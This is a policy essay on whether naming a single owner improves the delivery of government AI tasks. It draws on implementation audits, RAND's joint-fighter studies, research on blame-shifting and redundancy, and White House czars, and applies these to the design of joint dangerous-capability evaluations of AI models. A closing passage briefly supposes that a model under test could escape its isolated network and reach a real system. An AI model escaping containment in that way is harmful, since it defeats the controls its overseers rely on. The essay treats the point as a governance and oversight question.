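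The US government has repeatedly assigned AI tasks to named agencies. In late 2022, Stanford researchers examined 45 requirements from one law and two executive orders on AI, and found public evidence of completion for fewer than 40% of them. One order told agencies to publish plans for regulating AI, but nearly nine in ten of the agencies examined apparently hadn't. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, which summarises this work, calls for senior leaders who can get different agencies to comply consistently.

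GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a much better result for President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Agencies had fully met all 13 requirements that GAO examined. But the order contained more than 100 requirements, and GAO chose ones on management and staffing that were due by the end of March 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as GAO later noted, so even agencies that met every deadline may have achieved little that lasted.

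Trump's own AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tracks which organisation is responsible for each main provision and which others support it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations by 27 August 2026 and partly implemented another 54. Nine were in progress, and the Wilson Center could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reports that the government had met 38 of its 50 commitments after a year.

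| Tasks | Who counted | Number examined | Fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier US law and orders on AI | Stanford researchers, 2022 | 45 | Fewer than 40% |
| US executive order of October 2023 | GAO, 2024 | 13 of more than 100 | 100% |
| US AI Action Plan of July 2025 | Wilson Center, 2026 | 103 | 7% |
| UK action plan of January 2025 | UK government, 2026 | 50 | 76% |

The percentages range from 7% to 100%, but they don't show the effect of naming an owner. Most of these tasks had a named agency, so there is no comparison group without one. The named owners were also agencies rather than individuals, and a department can miss a deadline without anyone in it having to explain why.

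The counts also depend on what evidence the counters could see and how strict they were. When Stanford HAI tracked the 2023 order, it counted a requirement as implemented only if there was enough public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet, so work that an agency did without publicising it would not have been counted. The British government, by contrast, assessed its own progress. A completed task also may not have changed anything. For example, the Wilson Center credits CAISI with publishing several model evaluations but found no public record of how other agencies use them.

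Progress on the American plan was strongest where one department could finish the job by issuing a document, and weaker where several agencies had to keep coordinating. This difference may not be due to single ownership, because the weaker group also included tasks that needed construction or money from Congress, and publishing guidance is easier than building a power line, however many agencies are involved.

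A fair test would take similar projects and assign an owner to some of them at random. If naming an owner raised the share of projects that succeed from 40% to 60%, a large effect, researchers would need about 95 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, the International Network of AI institutes had published three joint testing exercises by July 2025.

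### Shared aircraft and their joint office

In *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (2013), the research organisation RAND compared four American military aircraft programmes run jointly by several services with four run by a single service each. Sharing should save money because the services pay for development only once and buy in bulk. RAND estimates that two services buying equal numbers of identical fighters could save at most about 20% of the cost of developing and buying them.

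But nine years after full-scale development began, the estimated costs of joint programmes had risen by an average of 65%, compared with 24% for the single-service programmes. Suppose two separate fighters were expected to cost $100 billion and a joint one $80 billion. After that growth, the separate fighters would cost $124 billion and the joint one $132 billion, or about 6% more. To break even over its lifetime, the joint programme would need to save 10.3% on operation and maintenance, but RAND estimates it could save at most 2.9%.

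The F-35, the largest of the joint programmes, had a joint office meant to stop each service from pursuing only its own interests. The office spent years comparing costs with performance and aimed to make the three versions 80% the same. But the Air Force wanted to use ordinary runways, the Navy needed to land on aircraft carriers, and the Marine Corps needed a fighter that could land vertically. At the start, the F-35 was expected to cost 16% less over its lifetime than three separate fighters. Nine years later, RAND estimated that it would cost 37% to 65% more.

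Single-service programmes also have managers, so the study does not test whether naming one helps. It does suggest that a joint office can do little when partners want different things, which also contributed to the problems with the NPOESS weather satellites. RAND's *The Department of Defense Should Avoid a Joint Acquisition Approach* (2014) advises the services to share complex aircraft only if their requirements are identical and stable. The parties to a joint AI evaluation could probably meet that condition for a secure test network, but not for how realistic the tests should be.

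RAND's evidence covers only eight programmes, and the ranges of cost growth overlap slightly, at −2% to 48% for single-service aircraft and 40% to 97% for joint ones. Nobody built the three separate fighters, so RAND estimated their costs, although it generally chose assumptions that favoured the F-35. The US Air Force paid for the study and had an interest in the answer.

### Blame for someone without power

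Even if naming an owner improves results on average, it could be harmful in a particular project. The political scientist Christopher Hood describes in *The Blame Game* (2011) how politicians and officials arrange organisations so that somebody else takes the blame. Delegation is one of their main methods. For instance, a minister might hand an unpopular decision to an agency and keep the popular announcements.

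*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. One participant could split 20 points equally among four people, including herself, or keep nine, give nine to a colleague and leave one each for the other two. She could also let the colleague choose between these splits. If the colleague chose the unequal split, the two people who lost out punished mainly the colleague, even though the first participant could have guaranteed an equal split.

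Unlike the colleague in the experiment, an owner without authority, such as the head of safety in the earlier example, would have no real choice. A developer's chief executive could still blame her when something went wrong.

This objection is serious if the owner has no power, but weaker if she can refuse to start the run. Besides publishing her letter of appointment, the parties can log each request she makes and, if it is refused, who refused it and why. The log should help a fair forum blame the right person. It will be less useful with journalists and the public, who may prefer a simple story about the woman in charge, and some good candidates will turn down the job for that reason.

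### Useful duplication

Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) challenges the assumption that two agencies doing the same job waste money. Landau argued that overlapping agencies can make a government more reliable than any one of its agencies, just as a spare control system can let an aircraft land when the first one fails. Merging the agencies under one leader may save money, but it also removes the backup, and nobody may notice the loss for years.

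Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model. If three evaluators work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But evaluators often share methods, suppliers and beliefs. If there is a 5% chance that a shared mistake misleads all three, and their other mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the ability rises to about 5.4%, even though each still misses it 20% of the time. A third evaluator is much less useful if she borrows the others' test questions. Sharing one contractor, as Irregular's customers did, can have a similar effect.

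Duplication has other drawbacks. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warns that people may take less care when they know others are also checking, much like the students in the bystander experiment. More evaluators also produce more false alarms. If three evaluators each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a danger, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 27%, so a developer that delayed its release for every warning would often delay it unnecessarily.

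A single owner could still commission two teams and be responsible for keeping them apart. This would be cheaper than running two projects, and it would deal with many of the random mistakes. But if the owner chooses both teams and writes both sets of instructions, both tests will probably miss anything she overlooks. The teams would need separate owners to protect against that.

### Losing or capturing the owner

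A single owner can resign or fall ill, or her employer can move her to another job. Frequent changes of owner have weakened the British SRO system, and CAISI lost two directors within a few months in 2026. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007), a study of the heads of US federal bureaus, found that longer tenure and earlier experience in the bureau went with better management ratings. Political appointees, who tended to have less of both, received lower ratings than career officials. The study was observational and the ratings came from the Bush administration, but it supports the common-sense view that an owner who has just arrived will struggle.

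The owner may also stay in the job but serve the wrong people, since a developer could win her over in the same ways it could win over an embedded evaluator. Winning over six people from six organisations would be harder.

Besides giving her a deputy and a fixed term, the parties could ban her from joining any of the tested companies for a period afterwards. These protections reduce the danger but don't remove it. A committee would not necessarily be safer, because members who depend on the same developer for access may all be reluctant to criticise it. A committee can also lose what its earlier members knew as its membership changes, and this is harder to notice because the committee still exists.

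### White House czars

American presidents often respond to a difficult problem by appointing a "czar", an official who is supposed to coordinate several departments. *Czars in the White House* (Vaughn and Villalobos, 2015) examines these officials. Many czars have no statutory authority and no budget of their own, so they rely on the president's support, which can fade when he turns to something else. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force also has no statutory authority.

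Richard Nixon's two energy czars show how much an owner's powers can matter. John Love, a former governor, took charge of energy policy in the White House in mid-1973. He had a small staff and limited access to the president, and oil companies could ignore him. He left in December. His successor, William Simon, ran a new Federal Energy Office, which controlled how suppliers allocated fuel under a law Congress had just passed, so oil companies had to deal with him. Long queues still formed at petrol stations that winter, and economists have blamed some of them on the allocation rules, so Simon's greater authority did not guarantee good decisions.

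Congress made the drug czar's position more permanent in 1988. The czar can refuse to certify an agency's drug control budget, as Barry McCaffrey did with the Pentagon's in 1997. McCaffrey could not spend the Pentagon's money himself, but his refusal forced its leaders to respond. An AI czar could have a similar power over several departments' safety testing budgets. A president who does not want to ask Congress for this power should probably describe the job as coordination, so that nobody expects the czar to answer for results.

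### When several owners are better

Several independent owners make sense when each can finish the work without the others and somebody can compare the results. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a good example, because a second team may find something the first missed. Early research on keeping AI under control is another, because nobody yet knows which approach will work and a single owner might put all the money into her favourite. Having several funders can also protect a researcher whose findings embarrass one of them.

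A single owner is better when two people's actions could conflict or when each might wait for the other, as when stopping a run, restoring a damaged network or telephoning a victim. If a network had two owners and each thought the other had approved an internet connection, having a second owner would have made the network less safe.

The two institutes in the six-party evaluation could therefore test the same model in parallel, under separate owners. They would write their own exercises and ideally hire different contractors. Neither would see the other's findings until both had submitted a report, because a team that knew the other had found nothing might stop looking. This would cost nearly twice as much, and the developer would have to support two sets of tests shortly before launch, so it is worth doing mainly for the most dangerous abilities.

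Parallel tests also add risk. If each test has a 1% chance of letting the model reach a real system, the chance that at least one of two tests does so is about 2%. Each network therefore still needs one person who can stop the run, and the two owners should tell each other immediately if either finds a fault in the isolation, while keeping their other findings private.

The institutes may then disagree about the model. They should not average their conclusions, because one team may have found a real danger that the other never looked for. The team with the alarming result should show the other how to reproduce it. If the other team cannot do so, the joint report should include both findings, and the developer should have to address the more worrying one before releasing the model.
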